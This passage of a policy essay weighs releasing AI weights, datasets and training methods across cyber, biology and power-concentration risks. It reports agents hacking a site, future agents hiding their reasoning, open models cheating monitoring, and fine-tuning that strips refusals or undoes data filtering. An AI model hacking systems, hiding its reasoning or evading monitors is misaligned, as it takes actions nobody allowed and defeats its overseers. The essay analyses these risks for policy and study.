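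Browsers are also easy to patch, because their makers can update millions of machines automatically. A company that runs its own GitLab server has to update it itself, and may do so incorrectly. The Hacker News reports in *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) that Alpine Linux had upgraded GitLab but still had the flaw, because the flaw was in Ruby, the language GitLab runs on. Organizations with less expertise than Alpine's experienced developers, such as a dentist's office, would probably miss this too.

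That weakens Saxe's argument, which is based on the number of defenders and chips. More chips can help find flaws and write fixes, but a hospital still has to find a time when it can safely restart its systems. Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that the people who respond to break-ins were already strained in October. Saxe recognises the problem, and wants defenders to use AI to fix old weaknesses such as outdated software, exposed administration pages and accounts that need only a password. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from CNAS, similarly argues that neither attackers nor defenders are bound to have the advantage, and that decisions about research and deployment can change the outcome.

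### What may follow from GPT-6 Astra

The next open models may be able to do much more than read fixes. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), AISI reported that both OpenAI models took over its most difficult simulated company network in every completed run. AISI had hardened the network and planted no way in, so the models had to do original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models Z.ai used for comparison in August, never succeeded.

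Like AISI's earlier networks, this one had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, which makes the result less representative of ordinary use for a closed model, but a fair guide to what attackers could do with an open model of the same ability.

GPT-6 Astra was public by October 25, when Lambert (2026) compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with it in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*. If open models stay four to seven months behind at hacking, one will match GPT-6 Astra by some point between late February and late May 2027. The lag might grow after such a large improvement, although it did not grow much after Mythos Preview.

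Faster updates alone would not be enough against a model like that, because a flaw can't be fixed until defenders find it. Defenders would have to use the closed model to find such flaws and get the fixes installed before attackers had an open equivalent. October was difficult even though defenders had spent almost five months searching with Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3 arrived. The months before an open equivalent of GPT-6 Astra will be of little use to organisations that haven't yet installed October's fixes.

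## Biological models and datasets

A vaccine takes far longer to reach people than a software fix does. The first Covid-19 vaccines became available about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was a record, and delivering them around the world still took years. If someone used AI to make a dangerous virus, the harm could continue long after defenders understood the cause.

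The most dangerous biological data has few legitimate users, and a single successful misuse could be catastrophic. For the hypothetical language model described earlier, a disaster causing 10,000 units of harm would cancel the gain if its monthly chance were 0.09%. For a narrow pathogen dataset with a gain of only 1.5 units a month, a chance of 0.015% would be enough, even if the dataset did no other harm. The case for caution is therefore much stronger for such a dataset than for a general model that millions of people use for other things.

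### Do language models help novices in the laboratory?

By early 2025, AI models were beating biologists at written tests. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to the evaluator METR (2026). The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. But laboratory work also takes practical skill, which a written test doesn't measure.

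Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial of this in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and each worked alone for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They attempted five tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus not known to cause disease. They were randomly assigned to use either AI and the internet (77 people) or only the internet (76). The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests.

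Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), although that difference could be due to chance. They also succeeded about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect, but it can't distinguish a modest benefit from none.

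So few people finished that the trial was much less informative than its designers had hoped. They had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Outside forecasters also overestimated the success rates. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their forecasts were 27% with AI and 12% without.

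The trial also differed from a real attempt in ways that could bias the result in either direction. The organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and the participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. But they couldn't study at home, and they had to stop after eight weeks. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by one of the trial's authors, says it is still unclear whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effects in the real world.

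### Bad advice or clumsy hands

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that the novices lacked practical skill and needed to watch someone do the work. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research institute RAND later analyzed the participants' chats and notebooks and found that bad advice was also a problem. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked at a task that required participants to pick the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and then join them.

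The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them completed the task, so clumsy laboratory work seemed to be the main obstacle. But many of the 56 requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones, and a few used the wrong method. Only 29 used a combination that could have worked, which raises the success rate for the hands-on part from 21% to as much as 41%. Those 29 may have been the most capable participants, so the others might not have done as well even with correct advice.

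Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. If errors in the advice held people back, repeating the trial with newer models could show a larger benefit. AI already helps a great deal when the whole task is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

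Practical skill may become a weaker barrier too. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Automated laboratories could reduce the need for even those. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes one in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and run the machines. People still have to prepare the chemicals and deal with some equipment failures, and the demonstrations didn't involve live cells or animals.

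Trained biologists may be a greater concern than novices. They are closer to Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" because their laboratory skills let them use good advice and recognise bad advice. GovAI recommends starting to develop trials with experts now, and repeating the trials of AI in biology about every six months.

The Active Site trial compared AI with no AI, so it doesn't directly show what open weights add. But the models it used had no filters, much like a downloaded model, and open-weight models have since overtaken the closed models of mid-2025. Anyone who can run a large open model can therefore already get whatever help the participants got, so withholding another model of that strength would now prevent very little.

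### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology as part of its hostile fine-tuning. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. OpenAI then trained the model to search the web and answer biology questions, some of which required finding errors that OpenAI had planted in laboratory instructions. OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars for computing.

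The altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. It did worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory instructions. On SecureBio's separate tests, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than an open model from DeepSeek that could search the web. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, and this contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

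That was a reasonable judgement about one release, but it relied on written tests and on OpenAI's threshold for high risk. OpenAI had put o3 below that threshold, although o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions. Being no more dangerous than o3 is reassuring only if the threshold was in the right place.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous biology by removing the relevant documents from its training data, which is called data filtering. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch to test how well this works. The models had the same design, with 6.9 billion weights each, and learned from 550 billion tokens of text, but the researchers filtered the text differently.

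The strong filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a small AI classifier to review the flagged documents in the final stage and restore the harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training did.

O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on fairly harmless facts that stand in for dangerous knowledge. On a version of the test that prevents a model from comparing the possible answers, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. But they matched the unfiltered model on subjects unrelated to biology.

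The filtering was also hard to undo. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning can usually remove safeguards that developers add after training, but the filtered models withstood 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. That attack took only about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, so a determined group could run a longer one. O'Brien and colleagues think good text for the fine-tuning would be harder to get than the computing power. The documents they used came from a project that cost over $200,000, and really dangerous material would probably require more expertise to assemble.

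However, the filtered models could still answer well when the researchers put a passage with the answer into the prompt. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of dangerous topics prevented this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could also read it without the model. Filtering should therefore be most useful for knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere.

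These models were small and the tests were mostly multiple-choice, so the results may not apply to the strongest models. OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. The company roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that reduction. This was a much milder step than trying to remove all the data, since a model can learn a fact from the half that remains.

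*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) suggests that details of the filter may explain such differences, but developers often don't publish those details. It also notes that the *Deep Ignorance* filter removed many harmless documents. A developer of a medical model would care about that loss even if scores on unrelated subjects stayed the same.

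### Biological design models

Biological design models learn from DNA, proteins or other molecules, and can predict a protein's shape or propose a new protein. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry recognized work on protein design and structure prediction. These models give novices little help with laboratory work, so they are most useful to people who can already make and test what the models propose.

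Evo 2, an open-weight model from the Arc Institute in California, was trained on DNA from many kinds of organism. Its makers deliberately left out of the training data viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tests whether fine-tuning on such viruses restores the model's ability to make predictions about them. It compares how well the model predicts genetic sequences, the effects of mutations and how severe a virus is before and after fine-tuning.

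The evidence so far suggests that this kind of filtering is fragile. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can build a durable safeguard when it removes a whole field of science, but apparently not when it removes a narrower topic. A model that has learned genetics from the genomes of other organisms may need little extra training to learn about viruses. Many viral genomes are also in public databases, so an attacker wouldn't have to pay experts to assemble them, whereas O'Brien and colleagues expected that an attacker would have to do so for dangerous text.

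The most useful measure of durability is how much effort it takes to undo the filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) compares a filtered model, as researchers fine-tune it on viral data, with an unfiltered model of the same size. In one test, retroviruses made up 926 of the 1,461 human-infecting sequences. The study repeats that test without retroviruses because a model that had relearned only them could seem to have recovered more than it had.

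Some developers publish a description of a biological tool but keep its code and weights private to protect its commercial value or limit misuse (AISI, *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?*, 2026). AISI and SecureBio tested how much protection this gives. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) gave AI coding agents a tool's training data and either the summary or the full text of its paper. Each agent had 12 hours and one data-centre chip to build its own version, without internet access.

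The table shows each agent's best of three attempts with the full paper, as a percentage of the original tool's score on one measure. ProteinMPNN proposes protein sequences that should fold into a given shape, and RFdiffusion3 generates new protein structures.

| Coding agent | Closed tool for designing molecules | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (closed) | 101.4% | 112.5% | 60.0% |
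| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 99.6% | 94.1% | Copied known structures |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 100.2% | 97.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T (open-weight) | 100.1% | 82.4% | 54.7% |

The average cost of an attempt ranged from about $13 for the closed tool to $31 for RFdiffusion3. Keeping the paper's details secret made little difference. For ProteinMPNN, the average score was 92.2% with the full paper and 84.5% with only the summary. Anthropic's Fable 5 refused to do the work, but the results for Kimi K3 show that an attacker wouldn't need Fable 5.

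An agent could score above 100% without building a better tool, because it could concentrate on one measure while the original developers had wider aims. No agent clearly succeeded with RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three tools. Some agents may have memorized ProteinMPNN's published code, since a check found signs of prior knowledge in 17 of 24 attempts. Even so, keeping code and weights private seems to do little to stop someone who has the data from rebuilding the simpler tools.

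### Restricting a narrow class of data

The agents received measurements, the one thing they couldn't have worked out for themselves. A program can design and train a model, but it can't determine how a mutation changes a real virus unless someone has done the experiment or can predict the result reliably. So withholding such measurements may cause a much longer delay, L, than withholding code.

Muthupandiyan and colleagues therefore call for more work on controlling data. They cite a 2026 proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues, *Securing dual-use pathogen data of concern*, which sorts pathogen data into five levels by how much they would help a model gain dangerous abilities, with restrictions to match each level. The proposal builds on a 2025 conference at Asilomar in California, where an international group of researchers endorsed controls on such data. The restrictions are meant for a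 narrow class of data, so most biologists could keep sharing data as before.

Cottier's structured access is one way to do this. A vaccine laboratory could train a model on the data owner's computers without holding a copy of the measurements that someone might leak or steal.

But a model trained on the data will have learned some of what the data contains, so a laboratory that takes the weights also takes some of the dangerous information. The owner may therefore have to keep the trained model too, allow the laboratory only to query it, and watch for anyone who tries to extract the data through thousands of queries. Cottier left open whether structured access was technically feasible and whether researchers would accept it as a compromise.

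Restrictions also have to come early. No one can recall genomes and measurements that are already in public databases, but the owner of new measurements can still decide who gets them. Deciding before the experiments begin would help, because scientists who expect to publish their data may resist a later restriction.

### The case against restriction

Restricting pathogen data could lead to deaths, because people who design vaccines and track outbreaks are among those who most need to know how viruses change. If a restriction delayed a treatment that would save 1,000 lives a year by one month, about 83 people would die as a result. To prevent as many deaths on average, the restriction would have to reduce the chance of a million-death pandemic by about 0.008 percentage points. It might well do so, but no one can measure such a small change, whereas the deaths from the delay would be certain.

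Filtering creates a similar problem. If fine-tuning easily restores what a developer left out, filtering barely hinders either a vaccine laboratory or an attacker. If restoring it is expensive, filtering hinders both. With structured access, the owner can approve the laboratory and refuse the attacker. But a small laboratory in a poor country may wait longest for approval, even if it is closest to the next outbreak.

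An attacker who has a model or dataset must still get materials and equipment, produce the pathogen, keep it viable and release it without being caught. In the Active Site trial, fewer than 7% of either group completed even the three core tasks, although the organisers had provided the laboratory.

These obstacles make a successful attack unlikely, but AI could help with several of them at once. Suppose an attack has five independent steps and the attacker has a 50% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is about 3%. Making one step certain would double that to about 6%, while raising the chance at every step to 60% would bring it to nearly 8%. A general language model is more likely to help with many steps, while a dataset is more likely to help with a single one.

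Even so, the dataset is the better candidate for restriction. Few people would be affected, and they could apply for access. Holding back a general language model because of its biological risks would keep it from everyone, including people who want it for programming or translation, and an attacker could still download last year's model.

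## Research methods, competition and the concentration of power

A pathogen dataset is useful to a few laboratories, but every AI developer can use a better way to train models. Weights let people run and adapt one model, whereas a training method lets developers with the chips and staff build new ones, some of which may be better than the original. Cottier ranked artifacts by potential harm, with algorithmic insights highest and training code lowest.

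Criminals can rarely use a training method directly. Cottier worried that the spread of such methods could bring more developers close to building transformative AI, and that each might take less care in order to get there first. But closer competition might also keep one company or government from gaining power over everyone else.

### How DeepSeek's method spread

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers, and explained how it had trained the model. OpenAI had released an early version of a similar model, o1, four months earlier, but described its training only in outline.

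The main idea in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is to let a model practise on problems whose answers a program can check. For each problem, the model writes 16 solutions. Leaving aside a second reward for correct layout, a right answer earns a reward r of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Each solution then gets a score that compares it with the other attempts:

**A = (r − average of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards**

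If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right solution scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. DeepSeek then adjusted the weights to make solutions with positive scores more likely and the others less likely, while limiting how far the model could change at once. Nobody had to write example solutions for the model to copy. During training, the first version went from solving 15.6% of the problems in AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, to solving 77.9%.

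DeepSeek published R1's weights but withheld the training data and some of the settings. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys the many attempts to fill these gaps. Two teams matched one of the smaller models that DeepSeek had released alongside R1. Their models, which were the same size, scored 72.7% and 73.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for DeepSeek's.

However, these teams had trained their models on solutions written by R1, a form of distillation, so they needed access to R1 itself as well as the paper. Hugging Face did the same on a large scale, having R1 write two to four solutions to each of 220,000 problems. Other teams applied the published method to their own models. According to *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025), the best open replication of this kind had reached 43.3% on AIME by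 April, with a model far smaller than DeepSeek's. So the method spread within three months, but none of these results shows that a team could rebuild the full R1 from the paper alone.

Withholding the paper would probably not have delayed others for long. OpenAI had kept the details of o1 to itself, and DeepSeek still produced an equivalent in about four months.

### What the leading companies still publish

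When OpenAI was founded in 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish their code and would share any patents with the world. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) describes OpenAI's later move to secrecy. Its co-founder Ilya Sutskever came to believe that open-sourcing AI was "just not wise". Others noticed that the company became secretive at about the time its models became commercially valuable.

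Google DeepMind used to publish a great deal, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that it had made publication harder. Its researchers now needed several approvals, and some papers had to wait six months, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reports that the Financial Times's sources said the aim was to protect the company's lead. If competitors can find an equivalent in four months, they may learn little from a paper published after six.

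For several of their largest models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, the number of weights or the amount of data, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Companies that publish weights can be just as secretive about methods. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes an index that scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose. Meta fell from 60 to 31 in a year and the French company Mistral from 55 to 18. The average score fell from 58 to 40, but this exaggerates the decline, because the index changed its criteria and added four companies that all scored in the bottom half.

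Most AI researchers have become more open with their code and data. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to examine 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. They found that the share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. They also estimate that the share of results other people could reproduce rose from 28% to 64%, but that estimate depends on an earlier study's attempts to reproduce only 22 papers.

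Companies still have a lot of influence over published AI research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that although the industry-funded share of papers had fallen by 14% since 2020, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding.

The leading companies seem to withhold mainly what would help a competitor. That includes the insights whose spread Cottier wanted to slow, but it can also include information about danger. In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside testers of their models could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

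### Does sharing methods make a race more dangerous?

Cottier argues against sharing insights because it helps the leading developer as well as its followers, so transformative AI arrives sooner. In Cottier's view, sharing also narrows the leader's lead, which makes competition fiercer and leads developers to spend less on safety. Cottier adds that the more developers there are near the front, the more likely it is that one of them makes a catastrophic mistake.

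The leading developer plausibly benefits from shared research methods too. AI research is so broad that no developer is likely to find every important insight first, and a company with more chips can apply another developer's method on a larger scale.

When the leader in AI publishes its research methods, its advantage shrinks, but when a rival publishes, the leader's advantage can grow, because the leader can use the rival's methods too. Suppose the leader has four times as many chips as its rival, and secret methods that get three times as much out of each chip. Its advantage is 12 to 1. If it publishes the methods, the advantage falls to 4 to 1. If it keeps them secret and the rival discovers a method that doubles what any chip can do, the advantage falls to 6 to 1 while the rival keeps that method to itself, and returns to 12 to 1 if the rival publishes it.

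In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) explains why a small lead could be dangerous. Suppose that making an advanced AI safe takes six months of extra work, which can begin only when the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a twelve-month lead can do the work and still be first, but one with a two-month lead would fall four months behind a rival that skipped it. The same problem arises if safety makes a system slower. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs at a hundredth of the speed of an unsafe one, which only a developer with a comfortable lead could use without being overtaken.

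Six months would be a long pause in 2026, when open models trail the best closed ones by two to eight months and closed rivals may be even closer. Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies allow weaker safeguards in response to a rival, which also suggests that companies would yield to competitive pressure.

Evidence that racing has already reduced spending on safety is harder to find. Kapoor and Narayanan think known techniques would have stopped OpenAI's agents from hacking Hugging Face in July, and admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. OpenAI may have neglected those precautions because it was in a hurry, but a careless company with no rivals could have made the same mistake. Some safety work also helps sell products, so competition doesn't always discourage it.

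The claim about the number of developers is partly arithmetic. If each of n developers independently has a chance p of making a fatal mistake, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, that chance is 3% for three developers, 10% for ten and 26% for thirty.

The developers may not be independent, though. If all ten used the same published method and it had a hidden flaw, their systems would tend to fail together. The chance of any failure could then stay close to 1%, but if they did fail, there would be no safe system left to help contain them. Bostrom makes this point against people who hope that many AIs would keep one another in check.

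Openness could also lower p, the risk from each developer. Bostrom suggests that developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about ability because they get better feedback on ability, so safety may benefit more from outside criticism. If that criticism cut each developer's risk from 1% to 0.3%, ten open developers would be no more dangerous than three secretive ones.

The arithmetic also depends on the first mistake being fatal. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that people noticed the misbehaving agents of 2026 while the agents were still bad at hiding what they did and far from causing serious harm. If warnings like these continue, developers can learn from small accidents before a large one happens. Many AI safety researchers expect that the warnings won't continue, because future agents may learn to hide their reasoning.

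Cottier also noted an opposing effect, which is that people who can already use a good model have less reason to build one. Many governments have based their national AI projects on Llama or Qwen when they might otherwise have trained a model from scratch. Shared weights can therefore replace a development project, whereas a published method makes one cheaper. But free weights won't deter a company that wants to sell its own model, or a state that wants one for its army. These developers are the most likely to be near the front of the race, so the effect probably does little to slow it.

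The chain is most convincing when a leader publishes an important insight shortly before someone builds dangerous AI. It is much weaker when a follower like DeepSeek publishes, especially if the leader already has a similar method.

### Short-term gains and long-term risks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached different conclusions about openness for different periods. He used the term to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing algorithms and ideas. In the short term, almost any increase in openness seemed desirable to him, because knowledge costs almost nothing to copy and more people could use existing techniques. He expected the gain to be small, since so much was already public in 2017.

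Over a somewhat longer period, companies might do less research if rivals could copy it immediately. They would still have reasons to do some, because talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish, and a company may profit from something sold alongside the free product, such as technical support. Webster gives similar reasons for China's open releases. DeepSeek's fame showed other start-ups that openness attracts investors and staff, and a company short of chips would struggle to serve all its users while training its next model. Bostrom guessed that openness would speed up progress when a developer chose it freely, but could not tell what a rule requiring it would do.

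The long-term answer depends on whose interests count. Nearly 1% of people die each year, so someone who cares mostly about people alive today may want advanced AI, and the medicine it might bring, as soon as possible. Someone who cares equally about future generations should worry more about extinction, which faster progress leaves less time to prevent. Bostrom thought openness would speed up progress only modestly, and that its effect on the race to develop advanced AI mattered more.

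Even people who care only about the present generation should accept very little extra risk to get advanced AI sooner. If it prevented every death, getting it a month earlier would save less than 0.1% of the people now alive. Raising the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would cancel that gain.

A developer can get the short-term benefits of sharing without the long-term risk by publishing early and stopping later. Early insights will have spread by the final stage anyway, so sharing them does little to tighten the race at the end. But as Bostrom points out, a developer who can stop sharing at any time can't credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. OpenAI started out open and later became closed, and its 2015 promises don't give anyone access to its methods today.

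On this reasoning, the case for publishing the leading companies' methods has probably weakened since 2017, because advanced AI is closer and an insight has less time to spread by itself.

### The danger of keeping AI in few hands

Secrecy has its own long-term danger. In November 2026 Axios reported on fears among staff at Anthropic and OpenAI about their companies' unreleased models. More than two dozen people spoke to the reporter, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest of these models could be sold safely. Parekh (2026), in *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*, summarises the options under debate, which range from using future models only inside the company to not training them at all.

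These options have very different effects on power. If a company doesn't train a model, nobody has it, but if the company trains the model and uses it only for its own research, it gets all the benefit. Suppose a company is three months ahead and its private model doubles the speed of its research. In a year it would make as much progress as its rivals make in two, and its lead would grow to fifteen months. Outsiders might not notice the growing lead, because they couldn't test the model.

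A large enough lead could give a company or government power that no one could take back. Governments have always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and programmers, and those people can refuse. A ruler whose AI did their work would depend on them much less. A company might gain similar power by doing better research than everyone else, or by breaking into any computer it liked. Elizabeth Seger wants openness to prevent this danger. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) asks how existing social structures could survive if only a few people held powerful AI.

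Publishing research methods would help prevent the concentration of power, but only up to a point. If everyone has the same algorithms, the developers with the most chips win, so Bostrom expects influence over advanced AI to follow existing wealth and government power. This may still be better than secrecy, because one company is more likely to make a decisive discovery alone than to own most of the world's chips, and openness reduces the first risk. But if chips are plentiful and only one last insight is missing, openness could help a small group find it and win.

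Leading companies can already use much more computing power than ordinary users. In Parekh's comparison, a 36-hour research run inside a leading company might use 31 million tokens, while someone on a $200-a-month plan could use about 3 million in the same time. Publishing a method wouldn't give that subscriber more computing power.

Developers of open models can also keep some power over the businesses that use their models. Lambert notes that hosting companies with revenue above $20 million need a separate agreement to offer Kimi K3, and that GLM-5.3's licence requires a security review for users above $10 billion. Courts have not tested most of these conditions, which may restrain large, law-abiding competitors but not criminals, who can ignore them.

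### Nonproliferation or resilience

Nonproliferation means keeping a dangerous technology from spreading. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed it for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They want governments to keep advanced chips and the weights of the most capable models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, much as governments already restrict the materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They expected the great powers to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any attempt at dominance, and did not propose that one country should have all the power.

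The case for nonproliferation is strongest where attack is cheap and defence is very expensive. Bostrom gives the example of a microbe that would be cheap to make, could devastate the natural environment, and would be unaffordable to protect against. Careful holders of the technology could not offset the risk from careless or malicious ones, so the risk would grow with the number of holders. If each had a 0.1% chance per year of releasing the microbe, ten holders would create a yearly risk of about 1%, and a thousand would create one of about 63%.

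Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to make society more resilient by identifying specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and investing in defences against each. They would also make AI companies liable for what their agents do, and set standards for how the companies run themselves. This approach doesn't require anyone to decide who may have advanced AI. It also works after a leak, whereas secrecy can fail completely if one copy gets out.

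Resilience takes time to build, and it works better for software, which defenders can update daily, than for people facing a new virus. It therefore makes sense to restrict a few biological artifacts and rely mainly on resilience elsewhere, as long as defenders can keep up.

Training methods are especially hard to restrict. Governments can count chips and track large shipments, but a researcher who changes jobs takes ideas to the new employer. Keeping those ideas secret would mean monitoring what thousands of scientists say and where they work. The officials in charge would also learn the methods and have a large say in which companies could compete. That might be justified if it prevented a pandemic, but it would increase the concentration of power that openness is meant to prevent.

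### Misaligned AI, misuse or domination

Supporters of open weights can point to the framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai. Tse and colleagues find "no substantial evidence" that releasing weights worsens loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, more than releasing a model through a closed service does. The 2026 incidents that Kapoor and Narayanan discuss are consistent with this, since they happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, which were working with their own models.

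But Tse and colleagues did not test the claim. They give it as their reason for leaving loss of control out of the framework, and say they will add this risk if evidence appears. Z.ai also has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it publishes open models. Evidence may be scarce because nobody monitors private copies. Tse and colleagues also warn that many products built on one open model can inherit the same flaw, including an ability to cheat monitoring. This could make a loss of control harder to contain.

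The claim also covers only weights. If shared methods led to a race, that race could cause an accident inside a company that never published anything.

People who accept all these facts can still disagree, because they fear different disasters. Cottier assumed, without arguing for it at length, that misaligned AI was a greater risk than catastrophic misuse. Cottier also thought that if misuse caused an existential catastrophe, one large actor such as a government would most likely be responsible. Such an actor could probably build or steal what it needed, so keeping AI from the public would do little to stop it.

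| Greatest fear | A leader publishes its training method | A developer publishes a strong model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | Harmful if it leaves a careful leader no time for safety work; outside criticism could offset this | Gives safety researchers a model to study, but copies any hidden flaw |
| Misuse by many people | Little immediate harm, because few people can train a large model | The more harmful of the two, because many groups can run it and remove its refusals |
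| Domination by a few | Useful to rivals that have enough chips | Useful to people who can't train their own model, until it is out of date |

The severity of each disaster matters as well as its probability. Suppose that publishing a method raised the chance of extinction by 0.2 percentage points and lowered the chance of a permanent dictatorship by 0.3 points. Publishing would then be better only if such a dictatorship were more than two-thirds as bad as extinction. No one has measured either change in probability, and how bad a dictatorship would be can't be settled by measurement.

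Some kinds of openness would help guard against domination without revealing training methods to competitors. Bostrom generally favours openness about a developer's goals, plans and governance, which could make rivals less afraid of losing and so less tempted to cut corners. Openness about abilities has more mixed effects. It can speed up the race by revealing a breakthrough, but it would also let governments and the public see how far ahead a company was. A company could let independent testers publish what its unreleased models can do while keeping its training methods secret.

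## Safety and defensive tools

Outside testers need software to examine a company's models, and much of it is free to download. People who disagree about sharing weights or training methods often agree that testing tools should spread. Many also want to share interpretability tools (which examine a model's inner workings), classifiers that detect misuse, records of incidents, and programs that find and fix software flaws. Most of these are safer to share than a frontier model, but several also help people who want to do harm.

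### Differential technology development

The preference for spreading such tools is older than the dispute over open models. Nielsen (2024) recounts in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* that Bostrom proposed in 2002 that people should try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) developed the idea for governments and funders in *Differential technology development*. Their example is climate policy, which promotes low-emission technologies. They suggest asking, for any given risk, whether changing the order in which technologies arrive would help.

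Sandbrink and colleagues describe three kinds of technology that can reduce the risk from another technology. A safety technology, such as refusal training for a language model, modifies the risky technology itself. A defensive technology, such as a software update that protects against attackers who have AI, reduces the danger without changing the risky technology. A substitute provides similar benefits with less risk. For example, a small model could take medical notes in place of a much more capable one.

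This approach works only if someone can foresee what a technology will do and can change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible, even late in the spread of a harmful technology. Cottier's differential diffusion applies the same principle to artifacts that already exist. The effects of a finished tool are easier to foresee because its owner can watch what a few people do with it. But the owner has less influence, since withholding the tool delays an equivalent by only L months.

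### Inspect and Petri

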